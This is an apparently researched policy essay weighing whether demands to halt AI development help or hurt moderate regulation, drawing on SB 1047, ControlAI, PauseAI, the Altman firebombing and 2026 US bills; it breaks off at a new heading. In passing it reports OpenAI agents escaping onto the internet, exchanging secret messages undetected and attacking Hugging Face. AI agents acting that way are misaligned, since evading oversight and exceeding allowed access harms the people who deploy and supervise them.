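ControlAI asks for more in Canada than in Britain, urging the country to negotiate an international prohibition on superintelligent AI. More than 30 Canadian MPs and senators have backed this, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*. ControlAI had met about 100 Canadian lawmakers by May 2026, so perhaps a third agreed, compared with nearly half in Britain for the milder statement. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that asking for more reduces support without eliminating most of it.

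By March 2026, ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers across several countries and more than 90 congressional offices in the United States, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026). The briefings have led to parliamentary hearings in Canada and two debates in the House of Lords, but no government has yet passed binding rules because of them. Ministers decide what most bills contain, and between late 2024 and late 2025 British ministers held at least 530 AI-related meetings with the industry and its allies, compared with about one with ControlAI.

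### Autumn 2026

Events in the United States came so close together in September that almost anything could have caused anything else:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 September | Sanders and Casar announce their ban; OpenAI releases its Astra model |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes an essay asking for slower AI development |
| 14 September | Trump calls the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" |
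| 18 September | Newsom orders faster implementation of a California law on independent oversight of AI companies |
| 22 September | Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, announces a plan to regulate AI |
| 23 September | Sanders and Casar unveil the text of their bill |
| 29 September | Trump and AI company leaders sign a voluntary accord |
| 16 October | Politico publishes Anthropic's draft bill |
| Early November | Trump says "I don't mind guardrails" |

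The best evidence for a positive effect is that Newsom and Moore both proposed moderate measures within three weeks of the first call by a prominent politician for a ban. Cappelletti attributes the proposals to ambition, since both governors may run for president in 2028 and wanted to show that they took the issue seriously. Ambition is compatible with a flank effect, because a candidate who wants to look responsible may benefit from comparison with someone asking for 20-year prison terms. But after a summer of hacking by AI agents, both governors would have wanted to look responsible even without Sanders's proposal.

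Trump's statements are harder to fit to the theory. ABC News reports that his "hoax" posts were a reply to Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk, who were asking for more government oversight, and not to the ban's supporters. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever requested regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Sanders had announced the ban eleven days earlier, but Trump still described the moderates' request as ruinous, so the ban had not made it look mild to him.

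The accord followed fifteen days later. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that it includes internal and external reviews of the technology. The companies and the White House may have agreed to voluntary measures to avoid compulsory ones, though the ban was too unlikely to pass to be much of a threat. The accord's content is more informative than its timing, because seven companies had already promised the Biden White House internal and external testing in July 2023. After three years of increasingly extreme demands, the federal government had obtained roughly the same kind of promise.

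Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reported on a CBS interview the president gave in November, less than a week after the midterm elections. Trump was open to working with Democrats on safeguards but did not want rules that would leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. Reuters added that it was unclear what level of safeguards he meant. This was a real change of tone from "hoax", but he was answering a question about China just after an election, and a change of tone need not mean support for any particular bill.

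### Anthropic's draft bill

If calls to halt AI give moderates room to ask for more, Anthropic should have been one of the first to use it. Instead, its draft bill asked for less than the FRONTIER Act, the main bill already before Congress. Hashim (2026) compares the two in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. Both bills require outside evaluators to assess models for catastrophic risk, but only the FRONTIER Act includes standards and licences for the evaluators. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects that they would then compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

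Blocking a dangerous model would also be harder. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that it would not have to weigh the harm of leaving the model alone. Both bills would override state laws such as SB 53, but Anthropic's would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions on company security, containment failures and AI that automates AI research.

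Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic would rewrite part of the draft. Anthony Cimino, who runs the company's federal affairs team, said the draft put into legal language a framework Anthropic had been promoting for months, and that only a few congressional offices had received it. The draft is a poor test of the September ban's effect because Anthropic had settled on most of the content before the ban.

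Hashim and the advocates he quotes reacted to the draft by comparing it with the FRONTIER Act and existing state law. None of them defended it as mild next to a ban, though they were unlikely to do so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected to the company offering such a text as a "template or anchor" as late as September, and wrote that it seemed content with a compromise "I would now find unacceptable". The "now" suggests that some advocates were asking for more than they had a few months earlier. If so, the range of bills they would accept had moved past the moderate option, which made Anthropic's draft look weak. A proposed ban can make a mild law harder to pass if it raises what advocates will settle for.

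### Other explanations for the same events

Better AI models could have produced both the extreme demands and the moderate ones. The pause letter came days after GPT-4's release, and Axios noted that Sanders announced the ban on the same day that OpenAI released Astra, which the company's president said might qualify as artificial general intelligence. A politician who watches AI become more capable can become interested in testing without anyone demanding a halt.

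Incidents caused by AI agents are the strongest alternative explanation for the shift in 2026, because people on every side cited them. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders described more than 1,000 OpenAI agents that found their own way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and went undetected for nearly two weeks. Amodei cited an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face as a reason to slow down. Hashim wrote that the policy window felt "wide open", and attributed the change since July to the summer's incidents and to warnings from AI company employees. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, however, credited the ban bill with pushing Congress to act. These stated reasons are imperfect evidence, since a senator who backs a testing bill because a ban has made it look safe is unlikely to say so.

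Incidents can't explain everything, though. A draft of the FRONTIER Act was circulating in June, before most of the alarming disclosures, and Hashim says AI safety was much less politically salient then.

Worries about jobs also mattered, and they make it harder to tell what a demand for a halt is about. When Sanders called for a pause in the earlier television interview, he argued that workers would be left behind. The March data centre bill was about safety, and the September ban was about losing control of AI. Many voters who liked the call for a pause may have done so for reasons unrelated to superintelligence, and the same concerns could lead them to support moderate rules.

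Groups lobby both for and against AI regulation. Trippenbach and colleagues mention several political action committees formed to elect legislators who would avoid regulating AI, while Anthropic spent months promoting its own framework. Organisations that want moderate rules have better access to Congress than those that want a halt. If a testing law passes in 2027, the simplest explanation will be that well-connected people lobbied for it.

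### What would count as evidence

A window shift caused by halt demands should leave different traces from one caused by events. Some of them are easy to look for:

| What to check | Suggests that halt demands helped | Suggests that they didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Moderate bills gain sponsors after a halt demand in a quiet period | They gain sponsors only after incidents or new models |
| Content | Moderate bills become stronger | They stay the same or get weaker |
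| Arguments | Sceptical legislators back testing as the alternative to a ban | Opponents of testing describe it as a step towards a ban |
| Place | Legislatures where halt campaigns are active move first | Legislatures without them move just as fast |
| Duration | The new position survives a change of government | The next government drops it at no cost |

Researchers could start with the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, because Congress publishes the date each member signs on. A jump in new sponsors after 3 September would be weak evidence that the ban had an influence, while a jump in July or August, when most of the incidents became public, would point to the incidents instead. Researchers could also check whether new sponsors come from states where the bill's opponents had been strongest, since the contrast with a ban should matter most to people who were undecided.

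Comparing countries would help separate the effect of a campaign from that of global events, such as the release of new models, which reach all countries at about the same time. ControlAI started work in Britain in December 2024 and expanded into Canada and Germany over the following year or so. If support for moderate rules rose in each country soon after the campaign arrived, but not in similar countries without one, new models would be a poor explanation. The comparison would still be imperfect, because campaigners probably go first to places where they expect a welcome.

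A campaign group such as ControlAI could run a much better test. It could randomly divide the 650 members of the House of Commons in half and send everyone the same briefing on AI risks, but ask only one half to support a ban. Some months later, an independent researcher would ask all of them to back a testing law. If 10% of the MPs who had not been asked to support a ban agreed, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to about 17.5% among those who had, and would be less likely to detect a smaller one. MPs also talk to each other and, in ControlAI's experience, recruit each other, so some of the effect would spread to the comparison group and the trial would underestimate it.

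## Have radical AI groups been used to discredit moderate ones?

Opponents of AI regulation have tried to discredit moderates by linking them to radicals. In 2024, some of them attacked a moderate California bill by calling its supporters "doomers", a dismissive name for people who think advanced AI may well kill everyone. In 2026, after a man allegedly threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home, some blamed the whole AI safety movement. It is much harder to show that moderates lost laws, money or public support as a result.

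### A moderate bill with worried sponsors

Nobody had attacked anyone over AI when California debated SB 1047, so the case shows how opponents can use a movement's beliefs and demands alone against it. State senator Scott Wiener's bill let AI development continue under conditions. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), it covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and exceeded a computing-power threshold, along with versions that cost more than $10 million to adapt. Developers had to protect these models from misuse and take "reasonable care" not to cause or enable a critical harm, such as a mass-casualty weapon. They also had to report safety incidents and undergo annual audits.

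The bill did have close ties to people who fear human extinction from AI. One of its three co-sponsors was the Center for AI Safety, which had published the 2023 statement on extinction risk. The others were Encode Justice, a youth group, and Economic Security Project Action, a progressive non-profit that wanted the state to build a computing cluster for academics.

The sponsors of SB-1047 tried to keep extinction out of the argument. Wiener called it "a light touch, basic safety bill" (Goldman, 2024, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*). Nathan Calvin, then at the Center's lobbying arm, told KQED that people could support the bill without finding "AI-terminator-wakes-up-and-kills-everyone scenarios" plausible.

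### What opponents said about the bill's backers

Some opponents still portrayed California's bill, which required safety tests, as a step towards halting AI. *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, a post on From the New World, attributed the bill to "unscientific Doomer billionaires" who paid the salaries of its co-sponsor. Another post there accused Effective Altruists of reframing their arguments for legislation "to slow or stop AI". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with its members' money and time, and its donors have paid for much AI safety work.

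The AI policy writer Dean Ball made the most detailed case of this kind in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*. Ball wrote that the Center for AI Safety had drafted the bill "in all but name", then described stronger proposals from other organisations. Gladstone AI had suggested making it a felony to release some open models, and a startup called Conjecture had proposed a multinational consortium and a ban on all AI development outside it. SB 1047 contained neither idea. Ball was inviting readers to judge a moderate bill by the most extreme demands in the same field, which is an example of the assimilation effect.

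Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator, replied to a list of the bill's supporters with connections to effective altruism by writing "EA just doing EA things".

Other opponents disputed the risks without attacking the people who raised them. The *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), from the tech trade group NetChoice, called the harms "entirely theoretical" and quoted research that language models "pose no existential threat to humanity". Representative Zoe Lofgren, in a letter from the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), wrote that the bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" at the expense of misinformation, discrimination and job losses. This objection doesn't depend on a radical flank, because someone who doubts that AI could help to build a bioweapon would reject SB 1047 even if nobody had ever asked for a halt to AI development.

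### Objections to the law itself

Many objections had nothing to do with extinction. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI development companies, sent Wiener a 14-page letter that never mentions doomers or the fear of extinction. Its lawyer argued that:

- a startup that modified a large model could come under the law, whatever it had spent
- executives would have to certify risks under penalty of perjury, although nobody could yet measure those risks well
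- fines could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones
- hackers could exploit the shutdown switch that the bill required
- the bill unconstitutionally burdened trade between states.

Open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use and modify, had a separate worry because the bill could have made them liable for what others did with those models. Lofgren expected them to stop publishing in response. The R Street Institute said the bill would gradually phase out open-source AI near the frontier. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, supported the aim of making developers more accountable but said the bill overlooked the public bodies and groups of researchers who also train large models.

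Even Anthropic, the AI company most associated with safety, had doubts about the bill. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, said in June 2024 that the rules were premature. After Wiener amended the bill, Anthropic told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its harms, though Fortune (2024) reported that the company still worried about overly broad enforcement.

The "doomer" label appeared mostly in newsletters and on social media, while opponents' letters to lawmakers dealt with liability, open source and weak evidence. If the label had been their best argument with politicians, they would probably have used it in the letters too. They may have used it in private conversations, which have no public record.

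### Did the label cost the bill?

The legislature passed SB 1047 comfortably. The state Senate approved it by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024 and approved the amended version by 29 to 9 in August, after a summer of attacks on the bill. The Assembly passed it by 49 to 15. In a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on, Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25%.

Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed SB 1047. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, when smaller models used in sensitive settings might be just as dangerous. He didn't mention doomers, extinction or a halt. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve.

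There is one sign that the argument about hypothetical risks reached Newsom. He wanted rules that guard against "demonstrable risks to public safety", the exact words Lofgren had used in her letter seven weeks earlier. The phrase is common, so this may be a coincidence.

Newsom's official reasons may not have been his real ones. Scott Alexander, who supported the bill, blamed wealthy donors on his blog Astral Codex Ten, relying on anonymous sources from the losing side. He singled out the investor Ron Conway, who gave $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall vote in 2021 and apparently lobbied against the bill. The bill's supporters have an obvious reason to prefer this explanation to one in which their own beliefs put Newsom off. Still, it fits what Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, predicted before the final vote, that venture capitalists would probably oppose the bill "irrespective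 of its content". If so, the label gave them an argument but wasn't why they opposed the bill.

Later events also suggest that the content mattered more. Wiener wrote another bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it in 2025. It relied on transparency and dropped the liability and shutdown provisions that had drawn the most detailed complaints. After the veto, Ball had proposed splitting SB 1047 into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protection and transparency. He had called the bill's backers doomers but was willing to accept some of what they wanted. The list of sponsors also changed between the two bills, so the content may not fully explain the different outcomes.

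Some of SB 1047's supporters warned the industry that it had turned down the best deal it would ever get, and that anti-tech socialists would write the next bill. Threats like this are supposed to help moderates bargain, but the next bill was milder.

### A lockdown and a firebomb

In November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place. Callers had told police that Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, was threatening to go to the company's offices and "murder people". According to Goldman, Kirchner had allegedly assaulted another of the group's leaders during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. He then disappeared and was still missing in April 2026.

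At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home, setting fire to a gate but hurting nobody. Less than an hour later, security guards at OpenAI's headquarters confronted Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas who had allegedly hit the glass doors with a chair. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) reports that police found a document on him about "our impending extinction" that threatened Altman. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and other offences. In July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, and *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that new details about his mental health emerged in court.

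Moreno-Gama had joined PauseAI's public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. In December 2025 he wrote: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) reports that a moderator warned him that calls for violence would get him banned. He also joined Stop AI's public forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned there. Stop AI says he stopped posting when told that it would.

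### Who got the blame

Two days after the attack, the White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan wrote that "the doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, told Goldman that when Eliezer Yudkowsky and others insist that extinction is imminent, no one should be surprised if someone "is driven to extreme action". She acknowledged that Holly Elmore of PauseAI US never advocates violence, but accused her of "raising the stakes about doom".

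Garry Tan, who had mocked SB 1047's supporters two years earlier, made the broadest accusation. In *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, Tan (2026) called the attack "the predictable endpoint" of a well-funded ideology and blamed Yudkowsky, the Future of Life Institute, PauseAI, the *New York Times* and politicians who "cited extinction risk to justify a regulatory land grab". That description would cover the sponsors of SB 1047, so the accusation extends to moderates as well as radicals.

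Parts of Tan's argument are weak. Tan calls Moreno-Gama a PauseAI member who held six "community roles", but PauseAI says he had no involvement beyond his messages. A Discord role is an account label that can mark anyone from a moderator to a newcomer, and Tan doesn't say what the six were.

Tan also writes that Yudkowsky "called for airstrikes on data centers". In a 2023 *Time* article, Yudkowsky proposed an international ban on large training runs and said governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke it. This is an extreme demand, but it concerns how states should enforce a treaty. Treating it as encouragement to individual attackers confuses a demand with a tactic, though this is an easy mistake to make when the demand involves force.

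Several people replied that the industry issues similar warnings. Altman himself has said that AI could cause mass unemployment and mass destruction. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* asked who had inflamed the debate in the first place. The reply is a good answer to Krishnan, because warnings from AI executives could just as easily frighten a young man in Texas. It is a weaker answer to Weiss-Blatt, because it does not rule out that such warnings radicalise people, whoever gives them.

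Fear of extinction is also too common to explain much by itself. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which more than half put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10% or higher. Almost none of the people with this view have attacked anyone. Warnings of extinction could still contribute to rare attacks, because even if they push only one listener in several million towards violence, a large enough audience will contain a few such people.

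Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, cautioned against conflating groups that want to destroy technology with those that want to regulate or pause it. The attacks that week made the groups easy to conflate. Authorities attributed the firebombing of Altman's home to hatred of AI, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After attacks on Sam Altman’s home, experts see parallels* that the home also came under gunfire within three days. A few days before the firebombing, someone had fired 13 rounds into the home of an Indianapolis city councillor and left a note reading "No data centers". Tan presented the Indianapolis shooting as a product of the same ideology, although opposition to a local data centre has little to do with superintelligence.

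### How the groups kept their distance

PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the violence in November and again in April. The Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's largest funder, said that "violence and intimidation of any kind" had no place in the debate. PauseAI (2026) also objected that "a handful of commentators" were using the attack to make the broader movement look extremist.

Even a group that secretly approved of an attack would probably condemn it afterwards. PauseAI US has stronger evidence of its sincerity. Before either incident, Elmore expelled Stop AI's founders over their plans to break the law, even though this meant losing committed activists. She told Goldman that the organisation vets its volunteers and tightly controls its messaging. Valerie Sizemore, a current leader of Stop AI, said members were anxious about being associated with the attack, but thought it made nonviolent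 organising more important, because such organising gives people "something other than violence to do".

Despite the early expulsion, reporters wrote about PauseAI and the other organisation together, partly because their names are so similar and partly because the suspect had used forums run by both. PauseAI US explained that the Discord server was global and separate from its own channels, but that distinction is hard to fit in a headline. A movement that wants a large public following needs open forums and cannot vet everyone who posts in them, a problem that a think tank publishing reports on audits doesn't have.

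Agustín Covarrubias is co-director of Kairos, a non-profit that encourages people to work on AI risks. He rejected the idea that the AI safety community was to blame. But he said that arguments about such high stakes can be misread as justifying extreme action, and that preventing radicalisation "needs to be an active, ongoing effort".

### Looking for measured harm

The accusations are easy to document, but their effect on moderates is hard to measure. A fair test would compare answers to the same question before and after the attack on 10 April, but the AI Policy Institute's June poll has no earlier equivalent. In that poll, 78% of likely voters preferred mandatory standards to no regulation. If the attack had reduced support for regulation by about 12 points, as the Barcelona riots did for the 15M movement, support would have been around 90% in March, which seems implausibly high. A smaller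 drop could easily have gone unnoticed, and even two identical polls of 1,000 people would miss a fall of less than about 4 points. The pollsters also asked about a policy, so their results don't measure trust in moderate organisations.

Fortune (2026) found that Instagram and TikTok comments about the attack mostly cheered the attacker on. Commenters are not a representative sample of the public, but their reaction suggests that violence can divide an audience rather than repel everyone.

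Two House members introduced the FRONTIER Act, a moderate testing bill, three months after the firebomb. The White House, whose adviser had blamed the doomers, agreed to a voluntary safety accord with AI companies in September. Moderates could evidently still get a hearing. They might have achieved more without the attack, but that is almost impossible to judge because the summer's hacking incidents also created reasons to regulate. More emerged in November, when California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, as International Business Times' *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported.

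American non-profits don't have to file their 2026 accounts until 2027, and those will show whether moderate AI groups raised less than in 2025. Lobbying reports come out every quarter, so researchers could already compare how much AI companies spent on lobbying before and after April.

Opponents were organising before either incident. Transformer reported that Leading the Future, a network of political action committees backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, launched with more than $100 million in August 2025, three months before the lockdown.

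By autumn 2026 many critics had turned to other accusations. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, describes accounts accusing people who warn about AI of running a paid influence campaign for left-wing or globalist agendas, or of entrenching OpenAI and Anthropic. Johnston argues that industry insiders and political groups were amplifying these attacks. Alexander was answering a similar claim, that AI companies exaggerate the danger to raise their share prices or shut out competitors. Neither accusation depends on a firebombing or a protest group, and the second is aimed at relatively moderate figures such as Amodei. So opponents would probably have attacked moderates even if PauseAI and Stop AI had never existed.

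Even a clear fall in support after April would not have shown that demanding a halt hurts moderates, because PauseAI was asking for the same thing on 9 April as on 11 April and only the violence was new. The man accused of the violence held no position in any AI safety group, so he is a poor example even of a violent flank, let alone of a lawful campaign for a ban. The fight over SB 1047 comes closer to testing the effect of radical demands, but most of the proposals Ball cited against the bill came from people other than its sponsors, who had not included a halt in the text.

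## Should AI safety advocates ask for a halt or for smaller steps?

Advocates drew opposite lessons from the veto of SB 1047, as Nate Soares describes in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). A friend of his who helped write the bill thought it had been slightly too controversial, and that a more watered-down version might have become law. Soares thought the bill did not make clear why anyone wanted it. He noticed that Senator Ted Cruz and JD Vance described AI regulation as a handicap in the race with China or a favour to big technology companies, and he took this to mean that politicians saw an attempt to regulate an ordinary young industry. He added that people who really expected everyone to die would hardly ask for annual reports, so asking for them looked "fishy".

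Soares admits that the evidence fitted both views and so couldn't settle the argument. The two friends were also disagreeing about two separate questions, how frankly to describe the danger and how much to ask for. An advocate can warn of extinction and ask only for audits, or ask for a halt because of job losses, as Sanders did on television. Many arguments about strategy are easier to judge when these questions are considered separately.

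### Public pressure for a pause

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US makes the broadest case for asking for a halt. She compares AI safety with the campaign for farm animals, where some groups work with companies and others attack them. The Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat, can welcome Tyson Foods' investment in lab-grown meat while the Humane League targets the company on social media. Elmore thinks AI safety groups have mostly worked inside companies and governments, leaving nobody to apply pressure from outside. That pressure would also help the insiders, because a company facing an angry public has a reason to let independent testers in.

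Elmore also wants to shift the burden of proof. If the default were that nobody builds advanced AI until it is safe, companies would have to justify each exception, whereas campaigners must justify each rule if the default is unrestricted development. This is the persuasion claim, since she wants a pause and hopes listeners will come to want one. She adds the provocation claim when she says that demanding a pause makes other safety rules look more moderate.

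The experiment by Baron and colleagues gives some support to the bargaining part of her case, but only if companies believe the campaign can hurt them. The evidence for the contrast part is weaker. An extreme policy can make a milder one more popular in a survey, but a peaceful group with radical demands did little to help a separate moderate group.

Elmore's newer argument, in *Overton window shift amnesia* (2026), is that people judge their own views by comparison with those around them, so once opinion has moved they sincerely remember having always been on the winning side. Almost none of the older people around her supported gay marriage in 2000, she writes, and few of them now remember opposing it. Past victories therefore look inevitable and current demands look hopeless. When she began organising PauseAI US, AI safety experts in Berkeley told her that voters didn't care about the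 issue and that extinction was too "weird" for a mass movement. Three years later, she reports, Americans ranked AI danger above abortion and guns, and former senator Mitt Romney had called extinction risk "our highest and most urgent national priority".

This is good evidence that the experts were too confident. It is much weaker evidence that PauseAI moved anyone, because AI became far more capable in the same three years, and Romney had already written an AI safety bill in 2024. People can also be too optimistic about radical ideas, because they remember the ones that won and forget the ones that failed. Elmore has cited the American ban on alcohol as proof that advocacy works, but that ban, itself a maximal demand, lasted only 13 years.

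### Telling politicians about extinction

Soares supports his case for frankness mainly with the reception of his book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before publication, they asked about seven national security professionals for comments. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Soares acknowledges that the praise is a selective sample, since few of the famous people they emailed without an introduction replied and most elected officials declined to comment.

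The members of Congress who praised the book in private would not endorse it in public. By Lehman's definition, this is evidence that a halt was still outside the Overton window in 2025. It also suggests that a few public endorsements could matter a lot, because some politicians already agreed and were waiting until it was politically safer to say so.

In a later discussion, Soares suggested that SB 1047 may have helped keep the Overton window closed. He argued that by avoiding the subject of extinction, the bill implied that nobody could raise it and be taken seriously, and that annual safety reports would nearly solve the problem. This is open to doubt, since the bill would have required much more than reports, and Representative Lofgren objected to it because she could see its supporters were worried about extinction.

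Another participant asked Soares whose vote a stronger bill would have won, given that AI companies and investors fought the mild one. Soares replied that he remembered expecting a franker bill to be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation, though he warned that hindsight might have affected his memory. He and his friend quarrelled largely because his friend wanted a law in 2024, while Soares wanted to change what people could say about AI.

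Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's strategy of briefing lawmakers directly, thinks the Overton window is a distraction. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026), he divides the work into getting lawmakers' attention, informing them, persuading them and finding something for them to do. He argues that persuasion is the easiest step because lawmakers don't want to die either. Nobody had told most of them about the idea of extinction from AI, so they had never rejected it. Experts had warned ControlAI that politicians would not be receptive to talk of extinction or superintelligence, yet 112 of the more than 150 British lawmakers it had briefed by February 2026 supported its campaign.

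*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) makes a similar diagnosis, saying that policymakers still worry about the wrong risks. Its author runs a think tank that briefs policymakers and advises readers to discount the argument for that reason.

One critic who replied to Alfour counted only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the signatories. Of the five the critic looked up, only one, Ben Lake, had spoken publicly about superintelligence. Another reader pointed out that signing a general statement has no downside for a politician, whereas a law that stops companies from making money has powerful opponents, so persuasion may be the hard step after all. Alfour answered that the aim is a series of public actions, each harder than the one before.

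ControlAI's record disproves the strongest version of the warning, that politicians will not listen to talk of extinction. It is weaker evidence about asking for a halt, because the British statement asked for binding regulation, and a smaller share of lawmakers agreed to the stronger Canadian one. A frank account of the danger combined with a moderate request worked best.

Frankness may work less well with the public, since messages about existential risk did worst in tests by Trippenbach and colleagues. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) recommends starting with the familiar democratic principle that everyone should have a say in decisions that bind everyone. This doesn't conflict with the finding about lawmakers, because a lawmaker in a private briefing can ask questions and check the answers, while a voter who sees one sentence can't.

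### Small wins and the ratchet

Trevor Levin, who works on AI policy, thinks campaigners rely too much on the Overton window metaphor. He prefers a ratchet, which turns one way and doesn't slip back. A modest law creates an office with legal powers and trained staff. The next request is then smaller, because legislators only have to expand something that exists. Levin's example in 2024 was President Biden's executive order on AI. Its reporting rules had part of the government collecting information about frontier models, and he expected this to seem natural soon.

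Levin also fears that radical proposals "poison the well". Officials have little time, so they judge a proposal partly by whether credible people agree on it, and an extreme one can make its supporters and their allies look unreasonable. He says the window metaphor makes this danger easy to miss, because nobody closes a window by accident while trying to open it. He regularly hears people in Washington mention Yudkowsky's remarks about bombing data centres. Sometimes the remarks seem to make a milder idea look reasonable, which is the contrast effect. At other times people cite them as proof that "doomers" want crazy things or don't understand politics, which is the assimilation effect.

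Others with experience of Washington disagreed with Levin. One replied that Congress now passes few laws, and that those it does pass tend to be either very ambitious or huge packages, so small bills have no special advantage. This objection is only partly right, because a huge package can include a small AI provision. Another had asked between 20 and 40 policymakers what annoyed them in meetings. None complained about radical ideas, but some disliked visitors who could not understand why a proposal was stuck. People with very radical ideas may not get meetings, so this sample probably understates policymakers' objections to them. Levin replied that larger demands are harder to present competently. Amending an existing export law is simple, while creating an agency to license AI training requires detailed knowledge of procedure.

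The ratchet's record so far is mixed. Levin's own example failed when Trump revoked Biden's order in 2025. But executive orders are the easiest rules to undo, and the AI Safety Institute that the Biden administration set up soon after the order survived under a new name. California is better evidence for the ratchet, since it passed SB 53 after the veto of SB 1047 and has since sped up a law on independent oversight. But the federal bills under discussion would override state laws, so a weak federal law could undo California's progress.

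*AI Safety Needs a Different Kind of Movement* argues against asking for little by pointing out that SB 1047 failed even though it was a fairly light-touch bill. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks modest demands always succeed. But the even lighter SB 53 passed, as Levin would predict.

Much of the disagreement comes down to time. Suppose adequate protection requires $n$ laws in sequence, and each has a probability $q$ of passing once the previous one has. The chance of getting all of them is

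$$q^n$$

With three laws and $q = 0.5$, the chance of passing all three is 12.5%. Levin used 2% as an illustrative chance of winning the ideal policy in one attempt, so small steps are better by that comparison if $q$ is above about 0.27, because $0.27^3 \approx 0.02$. But at one law per two-year Congress, passing all three takes six years. Someone who expects AI to become uncontrollable in three years should prefer the single attempt, unless the first law would substantially reduce the danger. Levin thinks two small wins would leave campaigners better placed even if they had only five years.

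By the same formula, a radical flank effect could matter more than it seems. If a campaign for a halt lowers $q$ from 0.5 to 0.4 for each law, the chance of getting all three falls from 12.5% to 6.4%. If it raises $q$ to 0.6, the chance rises to 21.6%. Even an effect on each bill too small for most existing experiments to detect would add up over a long sequence.

### Leicht's case against a pause

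Anton Leicht, whom 80,000 Hours introduces as a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls pausing AI "bad policy and worse politics" in *Press Play To Continue* (2026). He worries about association with protesters, but also about the kind of pause that advocates would get. According to a critical reply, *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* (2026), he argues that centrists won't support a pause, so it will depend on the more radical wings of both parties, whose objections to AI mostly have nothing to do with extinction. Those wings would be satisfied with a "second best" pause that applied only to the United States and left out measures such as export controls and limits on the models that companies use internally. Leicht considers such a pause worse than none.

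He also argues that a radical flank helps only if there is a moderate faction to benefit from it. He proposes instead to start with transparency rules, then add outside audits, and then use narrower laws for whatever risks remain.

The reply asks what happens if an audit finds that a system is too dangerous to build. People who want a halt believe this is already the case, so they consider a plan without an answer incomplete. The reply also predicts that American security officials would resist a one-sided pause and that the president would negotiate an international one instead. Leicht responded that this requires a movement strong enough to push a pause through Congress but too weak to stop officials from delaying it for months or years. He seems right that this is a narrow path. A reader also noted that the data centre bill by Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez did include export controls.

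Leicht and his critic agree that a popular movement against AI will exist whatever they do. In 2025, Leicht accused the AI safety field of "summoning spirits it cannot control". He thinks people worried about extinction could seriously harm their own cause by joining, because they would have some influence over the movement but too little to steer it towards a good policy. His critic thinks they should join in order to steer it.

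Events in 2026 partly support each of them. Public concern grew most around data centres and the environment, as Leicht would expect. But the Sanders–Casar bill in September was about superintelligence and loss of control, so people with those fears influenced the text more than his argument allows. The moderate faction he considers necessary also exists, and includes the Alliance for Secure AI, Encode and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act.

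### A pause with conditions

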